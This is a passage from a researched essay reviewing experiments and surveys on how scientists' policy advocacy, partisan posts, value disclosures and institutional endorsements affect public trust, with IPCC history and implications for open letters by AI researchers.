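*Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of spillover, from three experiments with 6,281 new participants on journals that endorsed candidates in the 2020 and 2024 elections. Some participants read a neutral description of a journal's history and mission, while others read the same description with extracts from its endorsement, as Pielke explains in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*. Those who saw the extracts trusted science less as an institution and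 were more likely to think that scientists' personal values shape their findings.

Syropoulos and colleagues found that the loss of trust came mainly from moderates and conservatives, while liberals showed no significant change. The result for moderates matters because it means an endorsement can reduce trust in science among people who are not committed to the other side. In an earlier account of the 2020 results, The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, the researchers added that people who trusted science less also said they were less likely to follow health advice such as wearing a mask. This association does not prove that the endorsements would have led anyone to stop wearing a mask.

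A partisan endorsement by a famous journal therefore seems to cause spillover, but an AI letter may not. Zhang warned that the finding might not hold beyond journals like *Nature*, which readers may treat as representing science itself. Presumably few readers see the Future of Life Institute that way. The journals also backed candidates, so a national academy that asked for limits on AI without naming a party might do less harm, or none.

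Pielke describes a case in which the damage spread in the other direction, from individuals to an institution. Frank Press was president of the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, known as "Star Wars". In 2006 Pielke asked him why the academy had never studied whether the system could work. Press replied that about 60% of its members had signed a petition against the system. He believed politicians would have dismissed any report from the academy, even one by a balanced committee, because the academy already seemed to have taken a side.

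This is one man's recollection, about twenty years later, of what he thought politicians would do. He never published the report, so nobody knows how politicians would have received it. But it is a problem for Pielke, who treats an individual's advocacy as mostly a personal matter and criticizes institutions most severely. If Press was right, the country lost an independent assessment because several hundred individuals chose to sign a petition. AI letters could have the same effect if most of the people qualified to sit on an assessment panel have already signed one.

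### Scientists who post like partisans

Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized scientists*, analysed what 98,000 scientists posted on Twitter between 2016 and 2022. They also asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics with different political leanings. In an earlier version of the work, *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) reported that 44% of the American academics had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

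In the experiment described in *Instructions of "Politicized Scientists"*, members of the public each read five profiles of scientists who varied in gender, field, seniority and university. Each profile included a short biography and a sample post. Participants rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10, and also rated how willing they were to read an opinion piece by that scientist. To encourage honest answers, the researchers promised to send participants the opinions of a real scientist who resembled their favourite.

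Scientists who expressed no political view did best. The table compares the others with them, using figures from the 2024 version.

| Scientist's posts | Credibility | Readers' willingness to read an opinion piece |
|---|---|---|
| **Strongly Democratic** | −11% | −10.7% |
| **Moderately Democratic** | −7% | −4.5% |
| **Moderately Republican** | −9% | −8% |
| **Strongly Republican** | −39% | −42% |

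When they later surveyed scientists, the researchers quoted a score of 7.2 out of 10 for a neutral scientist. On that baseline, a strong Democrat would score about 6.4 and a strong Republican about 4.4. A second sample of 2,000 Americans showed the same pattern.

Strongly Republican scientists did so badly because readers from both parties trusted them less. Democratic readers trusted neutral and Democratic scientists about equally but trusted Republican scientists less. Republican readers liked moderately Republican scientists best and lost some confidence in strongly Republican ones, though less than they lost in Democrats. Strongly Democratic scientists lost trust mainly among Republicans. The posts came from real accounts, so the strongly Republican ones may also have been harsher in tone than the strongly Democratic ones.

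The journalists rated economists described only as strongly Democratic, strongly Republican or neutral. They found the Republicans 33% less credible than the neutral economists and were 40% less likely to put their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The reductions for Democrats were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. This gap probably arose because many of the journalists were liberal, since conservative journalists were about as biased against Democrats as liberal ones were against Republicans. A scientist who wants to reach the public through the press needs the trust of journalists as much as that of readers.

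These penalties do not contradict Dr Wilson's results or show that advocacy in general is dangerous. A scientist who posts about abortion and immigration reveals a party preference and usually has no special knowledge of the subject, whereas Wilson revealed a policy preference within his own field. AI researchers who sign a letter about AI are more like Wilson, unless readers associate the letter with a party.

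Alabrese and colleagues ran a further test relevant to statements that only describe a danger. Participants saw either an economist who had posted about game theory or one who had posted a finding that strict immigration policies are linked to poorer health and a higher risk of death among migrants. The post about migrants was the same in every version and made no recommendation. In some versions, the second economist's biography also contained a political hint, either "Advocate for Equality" or "Proud Patriot".

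Republicans found the economist who posted about the migration study less credible than the one who posted about game theory, especially when the biography leaned left. Democrats found the migration economist more credible, unless the biography leaned right. So a scientist can lose some readers' trust just by reporting a harm, if those readers like the policy that causes it. Game theory is also more abstract than migration, but that can't explain why Democrats and Republicans reacted in opposite ways.

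Whether a warning about AI would divide people this way depends on whether they associate AI with a party. A finding that a model can deceive its makers doesn't threaten anything people care about as Republicans or Democrats. But it does threaten people who have invested in AI or expect a lot from it, and they may react much as Republicans did to the study of migrants.

### The epistocrat and the open debate

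Wilson and van Weel asked for policies, but neither said that science required them. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) tested what happens when a scientist says that science requires a policy. They use "epistocrat" for a scientist who treats a finding as proof that a policy is right, which leaves the public nothing to debate.

The experiments covered three German disputes: whether to close schools during the pandemic, whether to ban domestic flights to protect the climate, and whether to shoot wolves in residential areas. Nearly 2,000 people took part in each experiment. They first gave their own views, then read a short news article about a fictional scientist who argued for one side or the other.

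In both versions of one article, Professor Justus Schmidt, a psychiatrist, reports that young people are suffering badly under the pandemic restrictions. In the epistocrat version, he says there is no doubt that schools should stay open, and that politicians "must now listen to the science". In what the researchers call the honest broker version, he also sees good reasons to keep schools open, but adds that people are still getting infected, that the question is political, and that society should openly discuss how to weigh these concerns.

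Schmidt favours one policy in both versions, so he is not an honest broker in Pielke's sense, which would require him to set out several options and leave the choice to others. As the epistocrat in the first version, he is closer to a stealth issue advocate, because he presents a political choice as if it followed from his data, although he is open about which policy he wants. In the second, he is an open issue advocate who admits that his data do not settle the matter. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of advocacy, with no version in which Schmidt only reports his finding.

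The table shows the change in trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, when Schmidt invited a debate instead of claiming that science had decided. The last column shows how much trust in Schmidt increased for each point closer a reader's earlier views were to his advice, also on a scale from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Schmidt's advice | Effect of inviting debate on trust in Schmidt | Effect of inviting debate on trust in his evidence | Effect of one point of earlier agreement on trust in Schmidt |
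|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep schools open** | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.33* |
| **Close schools** | +0.15 | +0.20* | +0.50* |
| **Continue domestic flights** | +0.44* | +0.42* | +0.22* |
| **Ban domestic flights** | +0.38* | +0.44* | +0.39* |
| **Shoot wolves in residential areas** | +0.45* | +0.52* | +0.42* |
| **Protect wolves** | +0.37* | +0.33* | +0.40* |

For flights and wolves, inviting debate raised trust in Schmidt by 0.37 to 0.45 of a point, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. That is more than van Weel gained by acting as an advocate instead of an arbiter. How a scientist argues for a policy may therefore matter more than whether they argue for one, though the two results come from different countries and topics.

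The gains came mostly from readers who disagreed with Schmidt. Among people whose support for restricting air travel was one standard deviation below average, inviting debate raised trust in Schmidt by about 0.56 points when he wanted a ban. Among people whose support was one standard deviation above average, it raised trust in him by about 0.81 points when he wanted flights to continue. The corresponding gains among people who disagreed with him about wolves were about 0.72 when he favored shooting them and 0.58 when he favored protecting them. These figures combine the reported average effects with the reported differences between readers. People who already agreed with Schmidt trusted him about equally whether or not he invited debate.

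The result was different for schools. When Schmidt wanted them open, inviting debate raised his rating by about 0.28 of a point among his opponents but lowered it by about 0.23 among his supporters, so the average hardly changed. Some of those supporters may have thought he was retreating. Post and Bienzeisler suggest that after a year of constant news coverage, people had made up their minds about the scientists as well as the schools. The dispute over wolves had received the least coverage. Many people were still unfamiliar with AI when the pause letter appeared in 2023, but each year of argument about it probably reduces the effect of scientists' wording.

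Readers' earlier views mattered much more to their trust in Schmidt than whether he invited debate. On the domestic flight ban, people whose support for restricting air travel was one standard deviation above average trusted him about 1.2 points more than people one standard deviation below, roughly three times the effect of inviting debate. On school closures, the equivalent difference was 1.5 points, about ten times the effect of inviting debate.

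It is also uncertain which words produced the effect. In the version where Schmidt invited debate, he also mentioned the costs of his own proposal and spoke more politely, and the article was slightly longer with a milder headline. In the wolf experiment, the effect largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether readers felt the article left the question open for society. That supports their explanation, but readers who already trusted Schmidt may have been more willing to see him as open-minded.

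The researchers did not ask whether anyone changed their mind about schools, flights or wolves, and they suggest that the epistocrat might be more persuasive about the policy itself. They cite a study of COVID-19 vaccines in which frank information about drawbacks raised trust in the authorities but made people less willing to accept a vaccine. Campaigners may therefore have to choose between being trusted and getting a policy adopted.

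### Saying which values are at work

Douglas wants scientists to disclose their value judgements, since they can hardly avoid making them when they decide how much evidence is enough. Other philosophers fear that disclosure would backfire because the public still expects science to be free of values. In 2017 Elliott and colleagues tested this with a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, who had studied bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in many consumer products. Participants saw the last slide of a talk, where Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it does not. On some slides Spence also stated that public health, or economic growth, should be a top national priority.

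Elliott and colleagues concluded that disclosing a value made Spence seem less trustworthy, though readers who shared the value might forgive the disclosure. Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the experiment with 988 Americans, about twice as many as in the original, and reanalysed the original data with their own method. The table shows the change in trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7, with an asterisk for significance at the 5% level.

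| Comparison | Original data | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| **Spence finds no harm, instead of harm** | −1.1* | −1.0* |
| **Spence discloses a value, instead of none** | −0.5* | −0.1 |
| **Spence shares the reader's value** | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| **Spence discloses valuing health, instead of growth** | +0.4* | +0.6* |

The penalty for disclosing a value did not replicate. The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.01, calculated from their confidence intervals), so averaging them into a small penalty would be misleading. Hicks and Lobato suggest that the pandemic may have accustomed Americans to scientists who talk about protecting public health. They also used a slightly different scale and recruited participants from a different website.

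Under the new analysis, neither data set supported the benefit of sharing the reader's value. Spence's scores depended on which value Spence declared, even though participants disagreed about health and growth. In the replication, Spence averaged about 5.05 without a disclosure, 5.3 after putting public health first and 4.6 after putting economic growth first. The small overall penalty for disclosure therefore combines a modest gain for health with a larger loss for growth. Readers may think that caring about health is part of a toxicologist's job, but suspect a toxicologist who cares about growth of working for industry.

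Readers trusted Spence about a point more for finding a danger than for finding none. This effect was by far the largest and the one that replicated best. The difference was greatest, at nearly 1.2 points, among people who put public health first, but it was still about 0.75 among those who put growth first. A warning therefore doesn't necessarily reduce trust in a scientist, and reassurance can reduce it more. However, the introduction had told everyone that BPA was suspected of being harmful, so a scientist who found no danger may have seemed to be making excuses. The effect might be weaker for a danger that readers had never heard of or thought absurd.

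The sample also underrepresented conservatives (248, compared with 574 liberals), and BPA has never divided Americans as climate change has. Hicks and Lobato think disclosure might help in some disputes and hurt in others. On a question that already divides the parties, readers could infer a scientist's side from a disclosed value and react as people did to the partisan posts on Twitter.

### How a letter might use these results

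None of these researchers tested an open letter or a warning about AI, so any advice about how to write one is inference.

Post and Bienzeisler's results suggest the most specific change to how scientists write public letters. Scientists who oppose superintelligence could write that the evidence proves governments must prohibit it. They could instead write that they consider the danger serious enough to justify a prohibition, that a prohibition would delay some medical advances, and that the public should decide whether the prohibition is worth that delay. Both letters demand the same policy. If readers react as Germans did when the topics were flights and wolves, the second letter will earn its signers more trust among opponents of a prohibition and lose them little among supporters.

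The actual AI statements mostly avoid the epistocrat's tone. The 2025 statement on superintelligence makes strong public support a condition for lifting the prohibition, and it begins by acknowledging that AI may bring great benefits. But it does not say what people would lose under the prohibition, or that a reasonable person might refuse to accept that loss. A sentence saying so would be easy to add, although some signers might feel, like Schmidt's supporters on schools, that it weakened the demand.

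The results on partisanship suggest keeping candidates and parties out of a statement's text. They are less useful for deciding whether to balance the signatories politically, as the superintelligence statement did with Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, because participants in Alabrese and colleagues' study also judged scientists one at a time.

Signers could also state the values behind their threshold for raising an alarm, for instance that they would rather risk a false alarm than miss a catastrophe. Dr Spence's experience suggests that readers will not mind a value they consider proper to the job, as they probably would consider safety for an AI researcher. They may respond less well to a company executive who declares the same value, because they can see a commercial interest that the executive has not mentioned.

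Many people will never see the careful wording. The two versions of Schmidt differed in their headlines as well as their words, and outside the experiment a journalist writes the headline. Signers who want readers to know they consider the question open should say so in the same sentence as their demand, since reporters are most likely to quote that sentence.

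## Surveys of how the public and scientists see advocacy

Most people say they want scientists to take part in policy. For *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (2020), Cologna, Knutti and colleagues surveyed 884 German and American citizens and 1,107 climate scientists. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science on the team, reported in Scientific American's *The Public Wants Scientists to Be More Involved in Policy Debates* that 70% of the Germans and 74% of the Americans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies.

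The word "specific" may be too strong, because *Out With the Old Deniers In With The New*, a post on the partisan American site Daily Kos, quotes the statement as "scientists should advocate for climate-related policies, in general". When the team named a carbon tax, support for advocacy fell to 51% in Germany and 62% in the United States. If the two countries had equal samples, the German figure has a margin of error of nearly five points, so Germans may have been evenly split. Most citizens also did not want climate scientists to endorse protests.

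Scientists supported political and public engagement overall more than the public did, but American researchers were more cautious than American citizens about policy. Of the researchers, 59% thought scientists should advocate particular courses of action, 15 points lower than the share of citizens who did.

The team also asked how advocacy affected opinions of a fictional Professor Jones. When Jones openly supported climate policies, people found the professor just as honest and trustworthy as before, but less objective. Someone can be honest without being objective, like a father describing his daughter's football match. Similarly, a reader may believe that an AI researcher who signed a call for a prohibition reports results truthfully, but suspect that the researcher looks harder for flaws in reassuring papers than in alarming ones. That suspicion would matter little in a newspaper interview,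 but more if a government wanted the researcher to judge a company's safety tests.

The experiments with Dr Wilson's Facebook posts and Professor van Weel's garden tiles could have missed a loss of perceived objectivity, because their credibility score did not include that trait.

### Sixty-eight countries

The broadest evidence comes from *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), which Cologna also led. Between November 2022 and August 2023, 241 researchers asked 71,922 people the same questions. Of those surveyed, 83% agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in policymaking.

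According to *Is there global trust in science?*, 52% wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking, and 27% neither agreed nor disagreed. Approval of advocacy for specific policies is probably also around half, rather than 77%, because about a quarter of the sample neither agreed nor disagreed with such statements.

Opinions varied between countries, and people in African countries were especially keen for scientists to communicate with the public. Younger, richer, urban and university-educated people were more likely to want scientists involved in society and policymaking. So were people who trusted scientists, particularly in English-speaking countries. Conservatives and people on the political right were less likely to want this.

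Distrust does not fully explain the right's reluctance to see scientists involved in policymaking. Across all the countries, conservatives trusted scientists a little less than liberals did, but people who placed themselves on the right trusted them very slightly more than people on the left. In most countries, neither political measure was clearly related to trust. Some people therefore seem to trust scientists but still want them to stay out of policymaking. Advocates should worry more about these people than about those who never trusted scientists, because these people have more trust to withdraw.

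The researchers asked about scientists in general, defined to include economists, historians and psychologists, and did not name a policy. They ran the survey online, and in some countries they used English or French although most people there speak other languages, so they probably reached too many educated people in those countries. Because educated people approve more of scientists' involvement, actual approval there may be lower than the survey found.

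### Approving of advocacy and disliking a demand

A poll showing that most people want AI researchers to speak up about policy would be a poor guide to how they would react to a call for a ban. People who hear "climate-related policies" may think of policies they like. If the same people answered both of Cologna's questions, then of every 74 Americans who approved of advocacy in general, at least 12 did not approve of advocating a carbon tax. In Germany it was at least 19 of every 70, or more than a quarter. The true numbers could be higher, because some people may have approved of advocating a carbon tax but not of advocacy in general.

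People may also approve of advocacy in general because they expect to agree with it. People who trust scientists are more willing to see them involved in policy, and in the German experiments with Professor Schmidt, readers' trust depended heavily on whether they already agreed with him. If people approve of advocacy because they expect to agree with it, their approval doesn't show how they would respond to a scientist they disagree with.

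Even steady approval of advocacy doesn't guarantee that people will believe the advocate. Most people accept that a barrister should argue for a client, but they don't take the barrister's speech as a neutral summary of the evidence. Professor Jones seemed less objective after supporting climate policies, although most citizens in the same survey wanted climate scientists to do that. The public could likewise respect a scientist's decision to sign an AI letter and still discount that scientist's next paper.

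In their review of this research, *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) note that findings often differ. Some of the differences may come from treating legitimacy, honesty and objectivity as one thing.

### What holds scientists back

Many scientists say they are willing to advocate but have not done so. Fabian Dablander and colleagues surveyed more than 9,000 researchers from all disciplines about climate change, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Scientists and climate change* (2024). The table compares what respondents had done with what they said they were willing to do, as reported in *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate*.

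| Activity | Had done it | Willing to do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Climate advocacy** | 29% | 58% |
| **Legal protest** | 23% | 47% |
| **Civil disobedience** | 10% | 45% |

All these figures are probably too high for scientists as a whole. The team e-mailed more than 250,000 academics, fewer than 4% replied, and people who care about climate change had more reason to reply. Some of the researchers also wanted more engagement, including Adam Aron, who hoped the study would "wake people up".

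Dablander and colleagues explain the results with a two-step model. Before scientists are willing to act, they must overcome mostly intellectual doubts. They may think that advocacy doesn't work, feel they know too little, see themselves as different from activists, or fear repercussions and a loss of credibility. Those who are willing then face mostly practical obstacles, such as lacking time or skills, or not knowing of a group to join.

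On this model, fear of losing credibility helps explain why some scientists rule out advocacy, but not why so many willing scientists have never tried it. *How scientists can contribute* lists the same fear among the worries of willing scientists, so the division is not exact. Still, a university that wanted more of its staff to advocate might achieve more by giving them time than by reassuring them about their reputations.

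Advocacy is more common among scientists who assess the evidence for governments. When the journal *Nature* polled IPCC authors and editors in 2021, 66% said they engaged in advocacy related to climate change, compared with 25% of American adults in a poll reported in YouGov's *Most climate scientists expect catastrophe*. This suggests that many scientists see no conflict between assessing evidence on a committee and taking a side outside it. However, people may count anything from a public talk to a march as advocacy, so the figure does not mean that two thirds of the IPCC scientists had demanded a particular law.

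Interviews give a better idea of what scientists mean by credibility. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, analysed 2018 interviews with 47 climate experts, 27 in the United States and 20 in the United Kingdom. Interviewees who objected to advocacy feared that it would bias science, or seem to, and that scientists would abuse their authority by speaking outside their expertise. Those who favoured it wanted to defend science against misuse, or felt a duty to warn people of harm. The same person could hold views from both sides.

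Interviewees who worried about being suspected of bias worried mainly about suspicion from other scientists, who review their papers and can withdraw support. One recalled a senior researcher publicly accusing a group of younger scientists of seeking fame. Many younger interviewees wanted to advocate more but feared for their careers, and some planned to wait until they had made a reputation. The experiments on Wilson, van Weel and Schmidt did not measure loss of standing among colleagues, because their readers were members of the public. If AI researchers have similar fears, people with secure careers will be overrepresented among a letter's signatories compared with junior researchers who agree with it.

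One interviewee had said nothing about policy and was still accused of silently supporting the other side. Others found that audiences saw them as experts even when they spoke explicitly as citizens.

They also described how a scientist who means only to inform can drift into advocacy. The scientist presents a finding to policymakers and recommends nothing, but privately thinks the finding makes the need for a change of policy obvious. When the policy stays the same, the scientist concludes that the policymakers did not understand and explains the finding again. But the policymakers may have understood it and weighed the matter differently. A scientist who keeps repeating the facts until the policy changes is close to Pielke's stealth issue advocate, though without intending to deceive. AI researchers could do the same if they took a government's refusal to regulate as proof that it had not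 grasped the risk of extinction.

Deliberate stealth advocacy may be less common than critics think. The survey of COVID-19 researchers in *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers* included an experiment in which each scientist read about a study. Some read that its results suggested the disease had become endemic, which weakened the case for restrictions. Others read that the results suggested it had not, and a control group read about no particular result. The scientists then rated how important it was to draw attention to the study and its relevance to policy. If they had been bending science to their politics, they would have been keener to publicise results that supported their own view of restrictions, but neither opponents nor supporters of restrictions were. However, the scientists were advising an imaginary colleague, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part.

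Of the four groups in that survey, issue advocates made up only 14% and honest brokers 12%. The rest were moderate mainstreamers (45%) and issue advisors (29%), who keep out of politics but think their expertise shows what society should do. Only about one in ten researchers across all four groups scored below the midpoint on a scale of how far science should direct policy. The linear model that Pielke rejects is therefore popular even among scientists who do not think of themselves as political.

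### How Americans rate AI scientists

*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports an American survey showing that AI researchers start with a worse public image than climate scientists. Dror Walter and colleagues asked a national panel to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 items, which they combined into five factors. The table gives the simple average of the items in each factor, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is more favourable.

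| Factor | What it covers | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credibility** | Competence, trustworthiness, sharing the respondent's values | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| **Prudence** | Avoiding unintended consequences, cut corners and a sense of superiority | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| **Lack of bias** | Unbiased conclusions, overcoming human and political biases | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
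| **Self-correction** | Catching mistakes, taking responsibility for them, preventing fraud | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| **Benefit** | Benefits to the country and to people like the respondent | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

AI scientists received the lowest score of all, 2.33, for unintended consequences, compared with 2.99 for climate scientists and 2.85 for scientists in general. On trustworthiness, AI scientists scored 2.97, climate scientists 3.62 and scientists in general 3.56. This gap is about as large, so fear of unintended consequences cannot fully explain AI scientists' poor ratings. AI scientists were much closer to the others on competence, at 3.65, so Americans apparently doubt their knowledge less than their trustworthiness.

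In an earlier round, reported in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perception of scientists' credibility slips* (2024), 28% of respondents agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, compared with 54% for climate scientists. Only 12% had a lot or a great deal of trust in AI scientists to act in the best interest of people like them, compared with 39% for climate scientists. 59% agreed that AI scientists' work creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones, while 9% disagreed. Still, the average score for trustworthiness was almost exactly at the midpoint, so many people probably had no firm opinion.

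Liberals rated climate scientists, scientists in general and AI scientists higher than conservatives did. Averaged over the whole scale, the gap was 1.32 points for climate scientists, 0.85 for scientists in general and 0.28 for AI scientists in 2025, down from 0.48 for AI scientists a year earlier. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in opinions of climate scientists and 2% for AI scientists. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter said that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

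### Two readings of the AI scores

These results could mean that AI researchers would lose more trust by making policy demands than climate scientists do. Many American conservatives already distrust climate scientists, so another call for a carbon tax gives them little new reason to. AI researchers are not yet associated with either party. If their demands changed that, the gap of 0.28 could grow towards the 1.32 of climate science, and most of the growth would come from people who had previously judged them on other grounds. Zhang's finding that *Nature*'s endorsement did the most damage among people who had not expected it is consistent with this.

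Survey respondents rated AI scientists below the midpoint on lack of bias, and in 2024 only 23% of Americans agreed that AI scientists reach unbiased conclusions about their own subject. Respondents may have been thinking of commercial interests rather than party politics. AI researchers therefore have some party-political neutrality to lose, but little reputation for objectivity.

The same scores could also mean that researchers gain trust by warning about risks. If people distrust AI scientists for being reckless, a researcher who asks for caution contradicts the stereotype. Trust might rise more when a researcher demands a limit on the field's own work than when they only describe a risk, because they are then asking colleagues to give something up. Dr Spence, the fictional toxicologist, also earned more trust by finding a danger than by finding none.

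A warning could just as easily confirm the stereotype. Someone who hears an AI developer say that the technology might cause human extinction may reasonably ask why the developer is building it. An academic with no product to sell would be less likely to face that question. A warning could also improve the signer's reputation while damaging the field's, if readers admire the signer but conclude that the rest of the field is as reckless as they had feared.

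The survey cannot show which of these readings is right, because it did not give respondents a warning or a demand to read before they rated AI scientists. It also has no scores from before the pause letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023, because it first asked about AI scientists in February 2024. Both that round and the second, in February 2025, came before the call to prohibit superintelligence and *Pacing the Frontier*. Even a change between the rounds would be hard to attribute to a letter, because people were also reading about new models and lost jobs.

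In November 2023 the Annenberg researchers asked half their panel about "scientists" and the other half about "climate scientists". They could learn more by randomly dividing a future panel into three groups, asking one about AI scientists, another about AI scientists who have warned of catastrophe, and the third about AI scientists who have called for a prohibition.

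## The record of advocacy in climate science and public health

Climate scientists have argued about policy in public for decades, and health experts did the same before a very large audience during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their record includes factors the experiments left out, such as organised opponents, hostile governments and institutions with reputations to lose.

A historical case can refute a general rule, for instance that an expert body will escape attack if it never recommends a policy. It can also suggest how advocacy might damage trust. But it can't show how much damage the advocacy did, because nobody can observe the same country in the same year without that advocacy. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people forget the hundreds of open letters that caused no controversy.

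### "Never policy-prescriptive"

The IPCC describes its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". It can tell governments how much warming to expect from a given amount of emissions and what several ways of cutting emissions would cost, but not which one to choose. In Pielke's terms, it aims to be a science arbiter and, when it compares policies, an honest broker. In its communications strategy, it tells spokespeople to avoid public statements that people could interpret as advocacy.

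The panel was less restrained during its first assessment, between 1988 and 1990, when one of its working groups debated policy alternatives. Several developing countries objected because experts from rich countries outnumbered theirs and they did not want governments to design climate policy through the panel. Governments then moved the negotiations to a separate committee, and the panel came to think of itself as a scientific body.

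*Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes how governments first agree on an outline of each IPCC report. Scientists then write the chapters, and governments comment on a late draft. Delegates spend about a week going through the summary for policymakers line by line, while the authors judge whether each proposed change fits the evidence. Delegates can't normally rewrite a sentence without the authors' consent, but they can agree to delete it. Governments accept the longer chapters as a balanced view of the subject without discussing each line, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

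Neutrality of this kind can mean leaving out facts. While approving a summary for the panel's fifth assessment, several governments objected to a graph that showed emissions from richer and poorer groups of countries, though it contained no recommendations. The graph could have weakened their position in the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that the result was a summary by policymakers, not for policymakers. The philosopher John Broome, another author, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

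Governments also disagree about where description ends and prescription begins. In 2001 the panel published a diagram, nicknamed the "burning embers", that used colour to show how serious various impacts would be at different temperatures. Governments had already promised by treaty to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and the authors wanted to help them decide what counted as dangerous. An American government reviewer thought the diagram came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought it set the danger point too high. When the authors revised the chapter for the next assessment, an American reviewer found it almost "theological", but a German one wanted more discussion of the proposed 2 °C limit.

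### The charge of stealth advocacy

Pielke's complaint against the IPCC has several parts, and some are stronger than others.

Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) from 2002 to 2015, also took part in a task force that made recommendations to the governments negotiating over climate. In *More Politics and IPCC*, Pielke said this clearly conflicted with the chair's duty to be an honest broker. In July 2008 Pachauri told reporters that rich countries should "get off the back of India and China". Pielke (2008), in *The IPCC, Scientific Advice and Advocacy*, compared this to the head of an intelligence agency publicly criticising a foreign government, when the agency's usefulness depends on leaving advocacy to others.

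Two years later the InterAcademy Council (IAC), an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the panel at the request of the United Nations and the panel itself. The IAC's *Climate change assessments* judged the process successful overall but noted the criticism of its leaders' policy statements, and warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". The reviewers did not measure this effect. They also found that some authors had expressed high confidence in claims that had little evidence or were too vague to refute. These faults can damage a panel's credibility even if its leaders never mention policy.

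In *The Political Agenda of the IPCC* (2023), Pielke extended the charge of advocacy to the panel's reports. He argued that an influential group within the panel had adopted "transformational change" as a political goal. The fifth assessment had said there was no single pathway to stable greenhouse gas concentrations. The sixth, by his account, discussed changes to lifestyles, values and whole economies, including an end to economic growth. He concluded that the panel must choose between assessment and advocacy, with "no middle ground".

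Bruce Smith had already replied to the original charge in his 2008 review of *The Honest Broker* for Issues in Science and Technology. Pielke recommends broad committees as a protection against stealth advocacy, and Smith pointed out that the IPCC is already such a committee. His reply is stronger because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Saudi Arabia and the United States have both tried to weaken those summaries and would hardly have approved a call for degrowth.

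But Pielke took most of his examples from the long chapters, which governments do not approve line by line, and from the publicity for the final report, so the reply only partly answers him. The chapters are also poor evidence because their authors have to summarise what other researchers have published, and reporting that some economists favour degrowth is different from favouring it. Pielke concedes that a reader could find a different political story in almost 10,000 pages.

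The publicity is better evidence. The panel announced that "taking the right action now" could bring about the change "essential for a sustainable, equitable world", which is a recommendation, though a vague one. This statement and Pachauri's remarks were both public, so "stealth" is the wrong word for them. Both are open advocacy by people whose office requires them to abstain from it.

The panel's scenarios come closer to stealth advocacy, even if nobody intended it. Many of the fifth assessment's pathways to low emissions relied on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, which nobody had done at close to the necessary scale. Critics said this reassured governments that their targets were still within reach. National planners later began treating the technique as a standard option. The authors had recommended nothing, but their choice of which futures to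 model influenced which policies looked realistic. AI forecasts could have a similar effect if every scenario assumed that the leading companies keep racing, or that they all stop.

The panel's restraint has not protected it from governments that dislike its findings. The United States approved the panel's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, but put on record that its approval did not mean it endorsed the findings. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes the administration's complaint that many of these bodies "promote radical climate policies". The order also covered the UN climate convention, under which governments negotiate the policies that the panel declines to recommend, so it treated the two bodies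 alike.

Other governments have also made the panel's work difficult. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that in October they failed, for the sixth time in a row, to agree when to publish the next reports. They have since settled a dispute over the panel's budget, but in December they still had not agreed on when to publish, according to AFP's *Climate panel settles budget row but report deadlock persists* (2026). In the same week, Yandell's *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* (2026) corrected the president's claim that a UN climate group had withdrawn its earlier science. Trump was probably distorting an update to emissions scenarios that other scientists had proposed.

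Pielke could reply that the panel's leaders had already lost it its reputation for neutrality, and we can't test what would have happened over the past thirty years under more discreet chairs. Still, these events show that experts who recommend nothing are not always left alone.

### Büntgen and the neutrality myth

In 2024 the journal npj Climate Action published a short commentary by Ulf Büntgen, a geographer at Cambridge who reconstructs past climates from tree rings. Büntgen worried about climate scientists becoming activists, because "scholars should not have a priori interests in the outcome of their studies", and about activists who pretend to be scientists. Varsity reported that he also accused scholars of using information selectively and blaming too much on human-caused warming, which could damage the field's credibility. But he did not object to scholars taking public positions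 on climate.

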